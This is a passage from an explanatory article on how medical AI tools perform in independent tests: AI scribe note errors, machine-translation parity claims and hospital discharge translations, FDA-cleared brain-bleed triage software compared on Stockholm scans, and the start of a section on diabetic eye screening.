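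One family doctor told Glauser that his AI scribe doesn't hallucinate when he tells it to use only the transcript. Asgari and colleagues gave GPT-4 that instruction in capital letters, and in one such experiment it still produced nine hallucinations in 25 notes. Notes that clinicians wrote from transcripts in the same study contained slightly more hallucinations than the model's but fewer omissions, so a fair test of a scribe would include clinicians' notes for comparison.

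### A pilot with real patients

*Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, Jost and colleagues, 2026) covers 31 physicians at the University of California, Davis, who used an AI scribe in their clinics in July and August 2024. The scribe drafted 7,545 notes, and the physicians rated 356 of them for errors. They reported omissions in 18% of the rated drafts, hallucinations in 11.5%, and misused material from the conversation in 9.3%, such as a spouse's anxiety medication listed as the patient's. In 5.3%, they found an error that could cause serious harm if left uncorrected. One draft included an instruction for a patient with ankle pain to start aspirin, which was not the plan.

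| Test | Invented content | Missing content |
|---|---|---|
| Ontario: 20 products, two notes each | 9 of 20 products | 17 of 20 products (mental-health details) |
| Tortus AI: 450 notes from transcripts | 1.47% of note sentences | 3.45% of transcript sentences |
| UC Davis: 356 notes from real visits | 11.5% of notes | 18% of notes |

The scribe at UC Davis may have hallucinated less often than the model in the Tortus study, even though its reported rate was about eight times as high. The UC Davis rate is the share of notes with a hallucination, while the Tortus rate is the share of sentences. If the UC Davis notes also had 30 sentences and the errors were independent, 11.5% of notes would correspond to about 0.4% of sentences.

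That doesn't show it is the better system, because the notes were checked so differently. The Tortus reviewers had the transcript, while the UC Davis physicians judged notes of their own visits from memory, typically about four hours later. They could easily have missed a small made-up detail or forgotten that something was said. They were also volunteers, and most rated fewer notes than the 20 requested. The 5.3% figure is more informative than the others about the drafts doctors see, since it comes from real visits and covers both steps of the process. If it held for all 7,545 drafts, about 400 would have contained a potentially serious error before review.

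In the pilot's 960 notes with editing data, physicians changed a median of 9% of the words and left 143 notes, or 15%, exactly as the software wrote them. They may have read those notes and found nothing to change, since they found nothing wrong with 68% of the drafts they rated. But the average share of words changed ranged from under 2% for one physician to 69% for another, which suggests that physicians review notes very differently. Omissions are also harder to catch than inventions, because nothing on the page prompts the doctor's memory.

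### When the doctor cannot see the error

Some errors would get past even a careful reviewer. For *Propagation of Interpreter Errors by Ambient AI Scribes* (2026), Rabotin, Aguilar and colleagues scripted five consultations between an English-speaking clinician and a Spanish-speaking patient or caregiver, and wrote 20 mistakes into the interpreter's lines. Three medical students acted out the scripts, and the researchers played the recordings to two commercial AI scribes in August 2025. One scribe carried 11 of the 20 mistakes into its notes (55%) and the other carried 12 (60%).

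Most of these were mistakes in interpreting the patient's words. One scribe carried over eight of the ten mistakes of that kind and the other carried over all ten, but they carried over only three and two, respectively, of the ten mistakes in interpreting the clinician's words. When a patient said that his throat itched and the interpreter said it was burning, both notes recorded a burning throat. A clinician who spoke no Spanish would have written the same thing, so the scribes did no worse than the person they were helping. But the audio also included the original Spanish, so the scribes could in principle have done better. One of them sometimes did, as when it recorded a child's wheezing that the interpreter had left out.

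A correct note can also hide a mistake. In one consultation, the clinician told the patient to take Tylenol every six hours, but the interpreter said every four. Both notes listed six hours, so the researchers counted this as an error the scribes had not carried over. In a real clinic, the patient would have gone home with the wrong instruction, and the record would not have shown the mistake.

Other cases were hard to classify. In one, a clinician asked about black stools or bright red blood, the interpreter asked only about the blood, and the patient said no. Both notes recorded that the patient had no black stools, which nobody had asked about in Spanish. Rabotin and colleagues counted such cases as carried-over errors. Without them, the rates fall to 45% and 55%. The researchers saw only the finished notes, not the transcripts, so they could not tell whether the recogniser had failed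 on the Spanish or the language model had discarded it in favour of the English.

Twenty scripted mistakes are too few to calculate a reliable rate, and the scribes have probably changed since the experiment. But the experiment revealed a kind of error that the usual safeguard, a doctor's check of the note, cannot catch, because "burning throat" matches what she heard in English.

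## Machine translation: parity with humans on news, errors in hospital instructions

People usually want a translation because they cannot read the original, so they cannot check the result and have to rely on other people's tests. In March 2018, Hassan, Aue and colleagues at Microsoft reported in *Achieving Human Parity on Automatic Chinese to English News Translation* that their software's English versions of Chinese news were "at human parity" with professional translations.

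### What Microsoft meant by parity

Microsoft drew its test sentences from the 2,001 Chinese sentences in the 2017 news set of the Conference on Machine Translation (WMT), which runs a yearly competition and publishes its test sets. A vendor supplied new human translations and was told to work from scratch, without online translation software. Microsoft then paid bilingual crowd workers to rate translations online. Each rater saw one Chinese sentence with one English version and moved a slider from 0 to 100 to show how accurately the English conveyed the meaning. The researchers mixed in deliberately spoiled translations to catch raters who weren't paying attention.

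| Translation | Average score |
|---|---|
| Microsoft's best research system | 69.0 |
| Human translators, working from scratch | 68.5 |
| Google Translate, corrected by people | 67.3 |
| WMT's original human translation | 62.1 |
| Microsoft's public translator, October 2017 | 56.0 |
| Google Translate, October 2017 | 54.1 |

The researchers defined parity as the absence of a statistically significant difference between the human and machine scores. By the usual convention, a difference is significant if chance alone would produce one that large less than 5% of the time. Parity in this sense is a weaker finding than equality, because a test can miss a real difference, especially when it has few ratings. In Microsoft's own data, raters scored one sample of sentences three times, and in two of the three rounds the research systems did not differ significantly from the corrected Google Translate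 output. When the researchers pooled the rounds, the difference became significant. The research systems and the human translators still did not differ significantly in the pooled data, which had more than 1,800 ratings for each, so a small sample does not explain the main result.

Hassan and colleagues wrote that their claim might not extend to other languages or subjects, and that parity did not mean the translations were free of errors. As the table shows, the system at parity combined the output of nine models, while the translator that Microsoft offered the public scored 13 points lower. Anyone who took the announcement as a description of Microsoft's app would have greatly overestimated its quality.

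### Two re-evaluations

Microsoft released its translations and ratings, and two outside groups re-examined them within months. One group was concerned that the raters had seen each sentence on its own. Suppose a Spanish article says "El parque ha reabierto. El banco nuevo está junto a la entrada." The word *banco* can mean a bank or a bench. Software that translates each sentence separately might produce "The park has reopened. The new bank is next to the entrance." A rater who sees only the second sentence has no reason to mark it down, and might even prefer it to a human translation that says "bench". Anyone who reads both sentences can tell that "bank" is wrong.

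Läubli, Sennrich and Volk (2018), in *Has Machine Translation Achieved Human Parity?*, tested whether such errors had affected the result. They showed professional translators the human version and the version from Microsoft's best system side by side, and asked which was better. Some translators compared the meaning with the Chinese original, while others saw only the English and judged how well it read. All of them judged both single sentences and whole articles, which averaged about eight sentences. These are their preferences, leaving out ties:

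| What the translators judged | Preferred the human version | Preferred the machine version |
|---|---|---|
| Meaning, single sentences | 86 | 103 |
| Meaning, whole articles | 104 | 74 |
| Quality of the English, single sentences | 106 | 66 |
| Quality of the English, whole articles | 99 | 44 |

In the first row, experienced professionals using a different method reproduced Microsoft's finding. They had no significant preference between the human and machine translations when judging the meaning of single sentences. When judging whole articles, they significantly preferred the human translation. In a six-sentence article about an app, for example, the human translator called it "WeChat Move the Car" throughout, while the machine called it "Twitter Move Car", "WeChat mobile" and "WeChat Move". Each name might seem acceptable in a single sentence, but together they would leave a reader unsure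 whether they referred to the same app.

The human translations had a modest lead on meaning. The translators still preferred the machine version in 74 of 178 decisions, and they often disagreed with one another. The lead was larger when they judged only the English, which Microsoft had not asked its raters to do.

The second group, Toral, Castilho and colleagues (2018), pointed out in *Attaining the Unattainable?* that about half of the "Chinese" sentences in the test set had first been written in English. WMT's organisers had translated English news into Chinese so that the same set could be used for both directions, and Microsoft's system was translating those sentences back into English. Translated text tends to be simpler than text originally written in the language, and therefore easier to translate.

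Toral and colleagues asked two professional translators and three bilingual language-technology researchers to rank the human, Microsoft and Google Translate versions of 503 sentences. The evaluators saw the sentences in their original order, with the neighbouring sentences in view. Toral and colleagues then converted the rankings into scores, with higher scores for better translations. For sentences originally in Chinese, the human version scored 1.94 and Microsoft's 1.20, a significant difference. For sentences originally in English, Microsoft's version scored 1.06 and the human version 0.77, but the difference was not significant.

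Toral and colleagues also reanalysed Microsoft's own ratings. When they analysed only the sentences originally in Chinese, the human translations scored about five points out of 100 higher, a significant difference. This is the strongest evidence against the parity claim, because it keeps Microsoft's crowd workers and single-sentence scoring. Parity disappeared when they removed the easy half of the test, though they also used a different statistical method from Microsoft's.

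The evaluators' expertise also affected the results. On the originally Chinese sentences, the professionals ranked the human translation well above Microsoft's (2.25 against 1.20), while the non-experts had no significant preference (1.32 against 0.94). Professionals in the other re-evaluation saw no difference in the meaning of single sentences, but those who worked with Toral and colleagues could see the surrounding text. Expertise may help mainly when evaluators have the context they need to use it.

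Microsoft's human translators were not a very demanding standard. One human translation begins "Take a look of the astounding architecture", while the machine wrote "A sneak peek at the stunning architecture". Toral and colleagues suspected that the translator was inexperienced or had lightly corrected machine output, despite the instructions to the vendor. Their study was small, with five evaluators and one direction of translation. It also confirmed that Microsoft had made real progress, since every group of evaluators ranked the research system far above Google Translate.

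### What the yearly competition measures now

WMT has since adopted most of the changes that the two groups wanted. *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition that used only texts written in the source language, supplied them as whole documents and had professional annotators judge the translations. The organisers also used software to pick out news, social media and speech that would be hard to translate. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro did best overall, beating the other models in 14 language pairs. At least one system scored significantly better than the human translations in nine of 15 language pairs.

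So software did reach the level that Microsoft had announced too early, at least against the translators WMT hired. How good those translators were is uncertain, as it was in 2018. In the 2024 competition, human translations were in the top group for seven of 11 language pairs, according to *Findings of the WMT24 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues, 2024). The drop to six of 15 in 2025 does not measure a year's progress, because the languages changed. The 2025 competition added several, including Bhojpuri and Maasai.

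It also showed how far automatic scores can differ from human judgement. Programs that predict translation quality ranked a system called Shy-hunyuan-MT first in all but one language pair, but human annotators rated it considerably below the best systems. When the organisers released the automatic results early, they warned in *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* (Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues, 2025) that these could favour systems that generate several translations and use a scoring program to choose among them. Such a system selects its output with a program similar to the ones that then score it. A vendor could quote the system's automatic score accurately and still mislead buyers about how it compares with its rivals.

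Researchers still debate the value of judging whole documents. "Context Is Ubiquitous, but Rarely Changes Judgments", a paper in the *Proceedings of the Tenth Conference on Machine Translation*, does not necessarily contradict the 2018 result, since errors that depend on context can be rare and still determine which of two good translations is better.

WMT changed its methods again for 2026, planning to have people judge every system by comparing translations directly (WMT, 2026). According to WMT's description of the quality-scoring task, the reference translations in the 2026 data are machine output that people have corrected or software has selected. Without new human translations, the competition cannot repeat the 2018 comparison between software and unaided translators. The tests of language models also concentrate on open-weight models, which anyone can download (Kocmi, 2026, *WMT26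 General MT shared task*), so buyers will learn less about the commercial models.

Two of the 2025 findings matter particularly for hospitals. *WMT 2025 Machine Translation Benchmark* (Dranch, 2025) reports that dedicated translation engines such as Google Translate and DeepL scored below large language models on every task. Even the best systems struggled with specialised terms and non-standard input, which are both common in hurried emergency department notes.

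### Google Translate in the emergency department

A patient leaving an emergency department usually gets written instructions about medicines, follow-up visits and warning signs. Hospitals often have standard leaflets in several languages, but they can't translate instructions for a particular patient in advance, such as "come to the eye clinic at 8 on Thursday". Professional translation often takes several days, according to *Evaluating human in the loop strategies* (2025), and by then the patient has gone home. Many clinicians have turned to Google Translate instead.

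Google had introduced a new translation method by 2017 and claimed a large improvement. In *Assessing the Use of Google Translate for Spanish and Chinese Translations*, Khoong, Steinbrook and colleagues (2019) tested it on 647 sentences from 100 sets of instructions that emergency clinicians had written. Bilingual translators translated the Spanish and Chinese output back into English, and clinicians compared the result with the original. They judged 92% of the Spanish sentences and 81% of the Chinese sentences accurate. Errors that could cause clinically significant harm appeared in 2% of the Spanish sentences and 8% of the Chinese.

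In the University of California's news release about the study, Kurtzman gave the harmful share of the *inaccurate* translations as 2% for Spanish and 8% for Chinese, but the correct figures are 28% and 40%. As with AI scribes' notes, the share of whole sheets with an error is higher than the share of sentences with one. At six or seven sentences a sheet, about 14% of Spanish sheets and 41% of Chinese sheets would contain a harmful error if these errors occurred independently, and fewer would if they clustered.

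One instruction told a patient to "hold the kidney medicine", meaning to stop taking it, until speaking to the kidney doctor. The Spanish translation said to keep the medicine, and the Chinese translation said to keep taking it. The clinicians classed both errors as potentially life-threatening. Other errors began with the clinicians' typing. One had written "low back stain" instead of "strain", and the software translated it literally, as a spot on the back. Of the 44 sentences with a spelling or grammar slip, 20% were mistranslated in Spanish and 41% in Chinese, about twice the overall rates. An English reader would have easily understood most of these slips. They are a form of distribution shift that a benchmark made of edited news would largely miss.

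In *A Pragmatic Assessment of Google Translate for Emergency Department Instructions* (2021), Taira, Kreger and colleagues extended the test to seven languages spoken in Los Angeles. Twenty volunteers, none of them health workers or professional linguists, each read 20 common instructions in their native language and explained them in English. The translation kept the intended meaning in 94% of the Spanish readings, 90% of the Tagalog, 82.5% of the Korean, 81.7% of the Chinese, 77.5% of the Vietnamese, 67.5% of the Farsi and 55% of the Armenian.

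Only two volunteers read the Armenian translations, so the true figure could be anywhere from about 38% to 71%, but even 71% is well below the Spanish result. The volunteers had lived in the United States for an average of 23 years and could probably guess the English behind some awkward phrases, so a newly arrived patient might understand less.

Taira and colleagues reported an average severity score of 4.3 on a five-point scale, where higher is better, but not what share of the errors could cause harm. Despite the high average, one Armenian sentence advised patients to take an anti-tank missile for pain, where the English had ibuprofen. The scores also left out some failures, such as the first Farsi worksheet, which was illegible because it ran from left to right instead of right to left. The researchers had to fix it before anyone could rate the translations.

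Google has kept changing Google Translate since both studies, so their accuracy results are out of date. Neither study included human translations for comparison, so they also don't show how much better a professional would have done.

### Tests of newer systems

Members of the team behind the 2019 study have since tested Google Translate again, alongside OpenAI's ChatGPT-4. *Evaluation of the accuracy and safety of machine translation* (Kong, Fernandez and colleagues) reports that both tools translated at least 90% of sentences accurately into Spanish and Chinese. Google Translate's accuracy for Chinese had been 81% in the 2019 study. Accuracy was lower for Russian, at about 89% for ChatGPT-4 and about 80% for Google Translate, according to *Beyond translation*, a review of AI interpreting in health care. At most 6% of the instruction sets contained a potentially harmful error.

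A study at Seattle Children's Hospital had much less encouraging results, except for Spanish. In *Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence vs Professionally Translated Discharge Instructions*, Martos, Fields and colleagues (2025) had professional translators and Microsoft's Azure AI Translator each translate 34 sets of the hospital's actual instructions into four languages. Other professional translators then scored the results in 148 short sections, without knowing which versions were the machine's. An error counted as clinically impactful if it could harm the patient or impair or delay care.

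| Language | Sections with an impactful error, machine | Sections, professional | Whole instructions with one, machine | Whole instructions, professional |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 7% | 7% | 24% | 12% |
| Vietnamese | 41% | 14% | 82% | 38% |
| Chinese | 52% | 20% | 88% | 59% |
| Somali | 92% | 13% | 97% | 32% |

This is a full field audit, with independent testers and material from ordinary use. It also included professional translations of the same text for comparison. In Chinese, 88% of the machine's instructions contained an error that the scorers thought could affect care, as did 59% of the professionals'. The machine's rate looks bad even next to the professionals', but part of it must reflect how strict the scorers were and how hard the instructions were to translate.

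Whether the Spanish translations reached parity also depends on how parity is defined. For preserving meaning, the machine averaged 4.46 out of 5 and the professionals 4.54. The difference was not significant, so it would count as human parity under Microsoft's 2018 definition. Martos and colleagues used a stricter test that required evidence that the machine was less than 0.2 points worse. The machine narrowly failed because the confidence interval for the gap reached exactly 0.20. It passed the same test for completeness and error severity, but its Spanish read less smoothly than the professionals'.

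Martos and colleagues tested a dedicated translation engine, the type that trailed language models at WMT. The hospital had considered a language model from Microsoft's Azure service but rejected it, partly because the hospital's informatics leaders feared hallucinations in material for patients. Staff had also preferred the engine's output in a trial, but two sets of instructions per language is very little evidence. A language model might have done better, particularly in Chinese.

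The Seattle figures for Chinese seem hard to reconcile with Kong and colleagues' finding that at least 90% of sentences were accurate. Part of the gap arises because the Seattle study counted sections of 30 to 80 words, which usually contain several sentences and fail if they contain one bad error. The studies also used different texts, reviewers and software, and their results cannot show how much each difference contributed.

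The most recent hospital comparison favours language models, but it is very small. *Assessment of Artificial Intelligence-based Translation Tools for Emergency Department Discharge Instructions* (Wu, Mackey and colleagues, 2026) tested ChatGPT-4, Microsoft Copilot and Google Translate on four short sets of instructions, each translated into Albanian, Brazilian Portuguese and Vietnamese. Hospital translators, one for each language, found potentially harmful errors from Copilot and Google Translate but none in ChatGPT-4's 12 translations. A tool that made harmful errors in one translation out of ten would have a 28% chance of making none in 12. The average quality scores were close, at 3.79 out of 5 for ChatGPT-4, 3.60 for Copilot and 3.50 for Google Translate, and ChatGPT-4's only significant lead was over Google Translate in Albanian.

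None of the Vietnamese translations in Wu and colleagues' study contained a harmful error, whereas 82% of those in the Seattle study had an impactful one. The Seattle hospital had even trained its engine with 433 of its own professionally translated Vietnamese documents. But its instructions came straight from patients' records and had a median length of 243 words. Wu and colleagues used instructions of 65–109 words, which a physician had adapted from real ones and the other researchers had revised. The shorter, cleaner text probably explains some of the difference.

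The pattern across languages is more consistent than the error rates. HealthDay's *Machine translations similar to professionals for Spanish, Portuguese* (2024) reports that in a Boston study of standardised children's instructions, software came close to professionals in Spanish and Portuguese but fell well short in Haitian Creole. A hospital that tested only Spanish could reasonably conclude that its software was ready, then give Somali-speaking families instructions with serious errors on nearly every sheet.

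United States rules require a qualified person to review machine translations when accuracy is essential, so raw output should not reach these families. But the reviewer has to know the language, and a doctor who knows only English cannot check a Somali translation. Wu and colleagues cite a study in which only 8% of patients who preferred another language received discharge instructions in it. For the other 92%, the realistic alternative to an imperfect translation may be a sheet they cannot read, and the comparison with professional translators does not show which is safer.

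In all these hospital studies, reviewers judged the texts, but nobody followed patients home to see whether they took the right medicine or returned when they should have. The software is also older than the publication dates suggest, since Wu and colleagues published in April 2026 on tools they had used in September 2024. The results also do not carry over to asylum claims, court papers or benefit letters. Those documents use different vocabulary, and a wrong date or family relationship that would matter little on a discharge sheet could damage an asylum seeker's credibility.

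## Brain-bleed detection: regulatory test results and one hospital's scans

Radiologists can check a bleed detector's work more easily than doctors can check a translation, because a person reads every head scan anyway. Triage software for head CT (a scan made of X-ray slices) analyses each new scan, usually within a few minutes, and alerts a radiologist or specialist if it suspects a bleed, so that they can open the scan ahead of its turn. It makes no diagnosis. A scan without an alert keeps its place in the queue, so if the software misses a bleed, a radiologist still reads the scan, but later than if there had been an alert.

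### How the FDA clears the software

Most makers of this software use the FDA's 510(k) route, which requires them to show that a product is "substantially equivalent" to one already on the market. The older product doesn't have to look for the same condition. In 2018, the Israeli company Aidoc sought clearance for its bleed detector, BriefCase, by comparing it with Viz.ai's ContaCT, which looks for blocked arteries on a different type of scan. Viz.ai later cited BriefCase when it sought clearance for its own bleed detector. The FDA is still clearing new triage products, including one that looks for nine problems in scans of the abdomen and pelvis (Hall, 2026, *FDA Clears Emerging AI Triage Software for Nine Findings on Abdominopelvic CT*).

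The regulation requires makers to test the software on its own, without a doctor. The test must include enough scans from important groups, such as patients with related diseases or particular scanning machines. The regulation sets no pass mark, but makers commonly aim for 80% sensitivity and 80% specificity. In the stricter version of this goal, the whole 95% confidence interval has to lie above 80%, so a product tested on 100 bleeds would have to catch about 89 of them.

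The results below come from five summaries that makers submitted to the FDA. Four are copies republished by a company called Innolitics, and the fifth, FDA (2025), is the agency's own copy.

| Product and year | Scans | Share with a bleed | Sensitivity (95% interval) | Specificity (95% interval) | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aidoc BriefCase, 2018 | 198 | about half | 93.6% (86.6–97.6) | 92.3% (85.4–96.6) | Innolitics |
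| Viz ICH, 2020 | 261 | 47% | 93% (87–97) | 90% (84–94) | Innolitics |
| CuraRad-ICH, 2020 | 388 | 55% | 90.6% (85.9–94.2) | 93.1% (88.3–96.4) | Innolitics |
| Aidoc BriefCase, 2022 | 220 | about 47% | 96.2% (90.4–98.9) | 94.8% (89.1–98.1) | Innolitics |
| Scaida BrainCT-ICH, 2025 | 294 | 64% | 86.7% (81.1–90.8) | 88.7% (81.2–93.4) | FDA |

Aidoc's 2022 summary does not give the share of scans with a bleed, but its percentages are consistent with the software catching 100 of 104 bleeds and correctly clearing 110 of 116 scans without one.

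These are all enriched test sets, and the makers also decide which scans to use. In 2022, Aidoc excluded technically inadequate scans, including those with motion artefacts or severe interference from metal. One of the three institutions in Scaida's test had also supplied data for developing the software. Viz.ai's 2020 clearance covered only scanners made by GE and its subsidiaries.

FDA (2023) reports a larger test of Annalise's trauma software at several operating thresholds. On scans with slices up to 1.5 mm thick, the software caught 91.4% of acute subdural and epidural bleeds (those between the brain and the skull) at the lowest threshold, with a specificity of 86.7%, and 86.5% at the highest, with a specificity of 96.9%. On scans with thicker slices, it caught only 82.4% at the lowest threshold. The thin-slice and thick-slice test sets were not identical, so slice thickness may not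 explain the whole difference. Even so, a hospital that stores thicker slices should not rely on the 91.4% figure.

### Three products on the same Stockholm scans

Järlevi and colleagues started with 4,027 consecutive emergency head scans from one large Stockholm hospital, taken between August and December 2022. They used only each patient's first scan and excluded people with tumours or with another head scan in the previous two months. That left 3,902 patients, of whom 176 (4.5%) had a bleed.

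All three products had FDA clearance and the CE mark required for sale in Europe. The hospital sent the scans to the vendors, who analyzed them at their default thresholds, so a faulty installation at the hospital cannot explain a poor result. Aidoc agreed to be named, but the other two vendors stayed anonymous, so readers cannot compare those two products' results with the vendors' published claims.

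For the human comparison, the researchers used the hospital's original reports. An on-call radiologist, usually a trainee, had read each scan first, and a fully qualified radiologist had read it again within a few days.

| | Bleeds caught, of 176 | Sensitivity | False alarms, of 3,726 | Specificity | Share of alarms that were true |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product A | 108 | 61.4% | 105 | 97.2% | 50.7% |
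| Product B | 112 | 63.6% | 94 | 97.5% | 54.4% |
| Aidoc | 159 | 90.3% | 39 | 99.0% | 80.3% |
| On-call radiologist | 152 | 86.4% | 21 | 99.4% | 87.9% |
| Second radiologist | 168 | 95.5% | 17 | 99.5% | 90.8% |

A high operating threshold cannot fully explain the anonymous products' low sensitivity, because products A and B also raised more than twice as many false alarms as Aidoc's product. Even the upper ends of their confidence intervals for sensitivity, 69% and 71%, are well below the 80% goal in the clearance tests.

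Aidoc's Stockholm result can be compared only loosely with its 2022 clearance test, because the paper does not give the software version. Sensitivity was 90.3% in Stockholm and 96.2% in the clearance test, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Specificity was 99.0% in Stockholm and 94.8% in the clearance test, a difference unlikely to be due to chance. This may be because most bleed-free scans in an emergency department are plainly normal, while the makers' test sets contain more confusing ones. If the versions were similar, the clearance test considerably overstated how often this product would raise a false alarm.

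### How the researchers settled disputed scans

Three radiologists first sorted the original written reports into positive and negative without looking at the images. A radiologist with seven years' experience then examined the images if either original reader or any of the products had indicated a possible bleed. A neuroradiologist decided the cases that were still uncertain. The reviewers examined only 385 of the 3,902 scans, confirming a bleed in 176 and ruling it out in 209.

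The other 3,517 scans were negative for both radiologists and all three products, and the researchers counted them as free of bleeding without another look. Any bleed that all five missed therefore went uncounted. Järlevi and colleagues acknowledge that this could slightly inflate specificity, and they consider the risk of missed significant bleeds minimal. But missed bleeds would also inflate sensitivity, because they would be absent from the total of 176. If ten of the 3,517 patients had a bleed, product A's sensitivity would fall from 61.4% to 58.1%, Aidoc's from 90.3% to 85.5% and the second radiologist's from 95.5% to 90.3%. The ranking would not change, but all the sensitivities in the table are best read as upper estimates.

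The second radiologist's 95.5% is also effectively a result for double reading. The second radiologists missed eight bleeds, all of which the on-call radiologists had also missed. These eight are in the total only because at least one product flagged them, and Aidoc's flagged six. The researchers calculated that an on-call radiologist with Aidoc's alerts could have caught 169 of the 176 bleeds (96.0%), about the same as double reading. This is a best case because it assumes the radiologist would accept every true alarm and dismiss every false one.

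### Why half the alarms were false

About half of product A's alarms in Stockholm were false because bleeds were rare, even though the product raised no alarm for 97.2% of patients without a bleed. The table applies its Stockholm sensitivity and specificity to 1,000 scans, first with the share of bleeds in a typical clearance test and then with the hospital's share.

| | Half the scans have a bleed | 4.5% have a bleed |
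|---|---|---|
| Scans with a bleed | 500 | 45 |
| True alarms (61.4% of these) | 307 | 28 |
| Scans without a bleed | 500 | 955 |
| False alarms (2.8% of these) | 14 | 27 |
| Share of alarms that are true | 96% | 51% |

The software's accuracy on each kind of scan is the same in both columns, but its positive predictive value falls from 96% to 51%. A buyer who saw only the 96% could think the product was excellent, even though it misses almost four in ten bleeds.

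Some makers do this calculation for the regulator. CuraRad's summary, republished by Innolitics, gives a positive predictive value of 70% if 15% of patients have a bleed and 11.8% if only 1% do. It also gives 89.1% for the test set, although the reported sensitivity and specificity imply about 94%. Aidoc's 2022 summary gives 76.6% without stating the bleed rate it assumes, but the figure is consistent with a rate of 15%. At Stockholm's bleed rate of 4.5%, the same sensitivity and specificity would give only 47%.

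Aidoc's product did much better than that in Stockholm, where 80% of its alarms were correct, because its specificity was higher. Raising specificity from 94.8% to 99.0% cuts false alarms by about four-fifths. When a condition is rare, small differences in specificity can determine whether most alarms are correct.

Of the 110 structures that product A wrongly flagged, 85 were the falx (a fold of membrane between the two halves of the brain) or the large veins beside it. A radiologist can quickly recognise and dismiss such a false alarm, but must first stop to open the scan.

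### How typical Stockholm is

Alhasan, Azzam and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnostic performance and clinical applications of artificial intelligence for intracranial bleeding detection*, combined 45 studies and estimated that the sensitivity of commercial systems was 7.7 percentage points lower in clinical use than in benchmark tests, roughly a fall from 95% to 87%. They advise hospitals to expect a drop of about this size. Aidoc's sensitivity was about six points lower in Stockholm than in its clearance test, which is close to the estimate. Products A and B must have fallen much further if their clearance results were similar to those in the first table, so an average drop is a poor guide to how a particular product will perform.

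The estimated drop of 0.077 is also less certain than its three decimal places suggest. Alhasan and colleagues acknowledge that they compared different studies rather than following the same product from benchmark to clinic. The way they classed the studies is also questionable. They grouped two tests of Aidoc's software, one Austrian and one Swiss, with research algorithms, although another table in the paper lists both as commercial. Counting them as commercial would lower the simple average for commercial systems from about 91% to 89%. The group labelled as commercial systems in clinical implementation also includes a test whose data source is given only as a dataset. It is unclear how much these choices affected the estimated drop.

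Aidoc's product caught only 68% of the bleeds in the Austrian study, compared with 87% in the Swiss study and 89% in an American one. The Austrian result is a reason not to treat the product as a safe choice everywhere. The studies may have used different versions of the software, and their patients and scanners also differed.

The types of bleed in the Stockholm scans explain very little of a sensitivity as low as 61%. In the meta-analysis, commercial systems caught 95% of bleeds within the brain tissue but only 84% of subdural and subarachnoid bleeds, which spread over the brain's surface. These surface bleeds made up 72% of the findings in Stockholm and 46% in Scaida's clearance test, but applying the pooled sensitivity for each type to either mix gives an expected sensitivity of about 87%. The size of the bleeds may matter more. Those that human readers missed in Stockholm were mostly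 very small, shallow subdural bleeds, and the five clearance summaries do not report how large their bleeds were.

Another hospital comparison, *Performance of AI vs radiology residents in the detection of intracranial hemorrhage* (2026), found a result between the extremes. Software caught 84.0% of bleeds in 2,153 emergency scans, while trainee radiologists caught 96.4%. The software caught 94.1% of bleeds on scans ordered for a suspected blocked artery but only 80.6% on those ordered for a suspected bleed, where doctors would most want its help.

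Products improve, so field results can be out of date by the time they are published. *Diagnostic performance and confidence of an optimized deep-learning algorithm* compares two prototypes of one program on the same 996 scans. The early prototype caught 80 of 103 bleeds and the later one 91, though false alarms doubled from 22 to 44. *Real-World Integration of an Automated Tool for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection* (2026) tested version 1.0 of RAPID ICH, which had a sensitivity of 89.9% in its clearance test. Version 3.0 has since been cleared with a sensitivity of 96.8%. Someone would have to test version 3.0 on ordinary scans to find out how much of that improvement reaches patients.

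Fracture detectors show a similar pattern. *Artificial intelligence for fracture detection on computed tomography* (Husarek, Fuchss and colleagues, 2026), a meta-analysis of 44 studies, reports a sensitivity of 94% on test data from the developers' own group or hospital and 85% on data collected independently. Sensitivity ranged from 68% to 80% among commercial products.

### Whether alerts save time

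Triage software is meant to save time, so its accuracy matters mainly because a bleed it misses is read no sooner. In Aidoc's 2018 clearance study, as republished by Innolitics, radiologists took an average of 72.6 minutes to open a scan with a bleed, while the software sent its alert after 4.5 minutes. Aidoc concluded that the software could save 68 minutes on average, but that figure comes from 59 patients and assumes that the radiologist acts on the alert immediately.

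Alhasan and colleagues also report large benefits from these systems. The average time from a patient's arrival to a treatment decision fell from 92 to 68 minutes, and the time until staff learned of a critical case fell from 75 to 32 minutes. Triage accuracy rose from 86% to 94%. These benefits could outweigh a moderate loss of sensitivity, since radiologists still read the scans that the systems don't flag. But the 24-minute saving in time to a treatment decision is doubtful, because the paper's table of individual products shows savings of only 5 to 12 minutes.

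The benefit also depends on how long scans normally wait. *Implementation of Machine Learning Software on the Radiology Worklist* (2021) measured delays at an academic medical centre that used Aidoc's software. Among outpatients, the median wait before a radiologist opened the scan was 35 minutes with an alert and 326 minutes without one, though only 39 outpatient scans had alerts. In the emergency department, the medians were 14 and 16 minutes, and the difference was not significant. Radiologists were already opening those scans so quickly that the software could save little time.

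## Diabetic eye screening: two independent comparisons of commercial systems

In diabetic eye screening, health services hope to let software clear the lowest-risk patients without anyone looking at their photographs. A missed case could then go unnoticed until the next appointment, a year or two later. Head scans carry less of this risk because radiologists read every one, whether or not software flags a bleed.

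Diabetic retinopathy is damage that diabetes causes to the small blood vessels of the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye. It affects about 30% of people with diabetes, according to Retinal Physician's *AI screening for diabetic retinopathy*, and is a leading cause of preventable blindness in working-age adults. Early treatment can save sight, so screening programmes regularly photograph the retinas of people with diabetes. Trained graders check the pictures, more than 12 million a year in England alone.

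### What counts as referable

Graders sort the damage by severity. One tiny bulge in a blood vessel or one spot of blood is enough for a grade of mild retinopathy. Moderate and severe retinopathy involve more widespread damage. In proliferative retinopathy, the most dangerous stage, fragile new vessels grow. Graders also look for maculopathy, which is damage to the central part of the retina that people use for reading and recognising faces.

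A case is "referable" if the programme's rules call for a specialist to see the patient. The two programmes in these comparisons have different rules:

| Graders' finding | England | US veterans' hospitals |
|---|---|---|
| No retinopathy | Not referable | Not referable |
| Mild retinopathy, no maculopathy | Not referable | Referable |
| Mild retinopathy with maculopathy | Referable | Referable |
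| Moderate, severe or proliferative retinopathy | Referable | Referable |
| Photographs too poor to grade | Separate category | Counted with referable cases |

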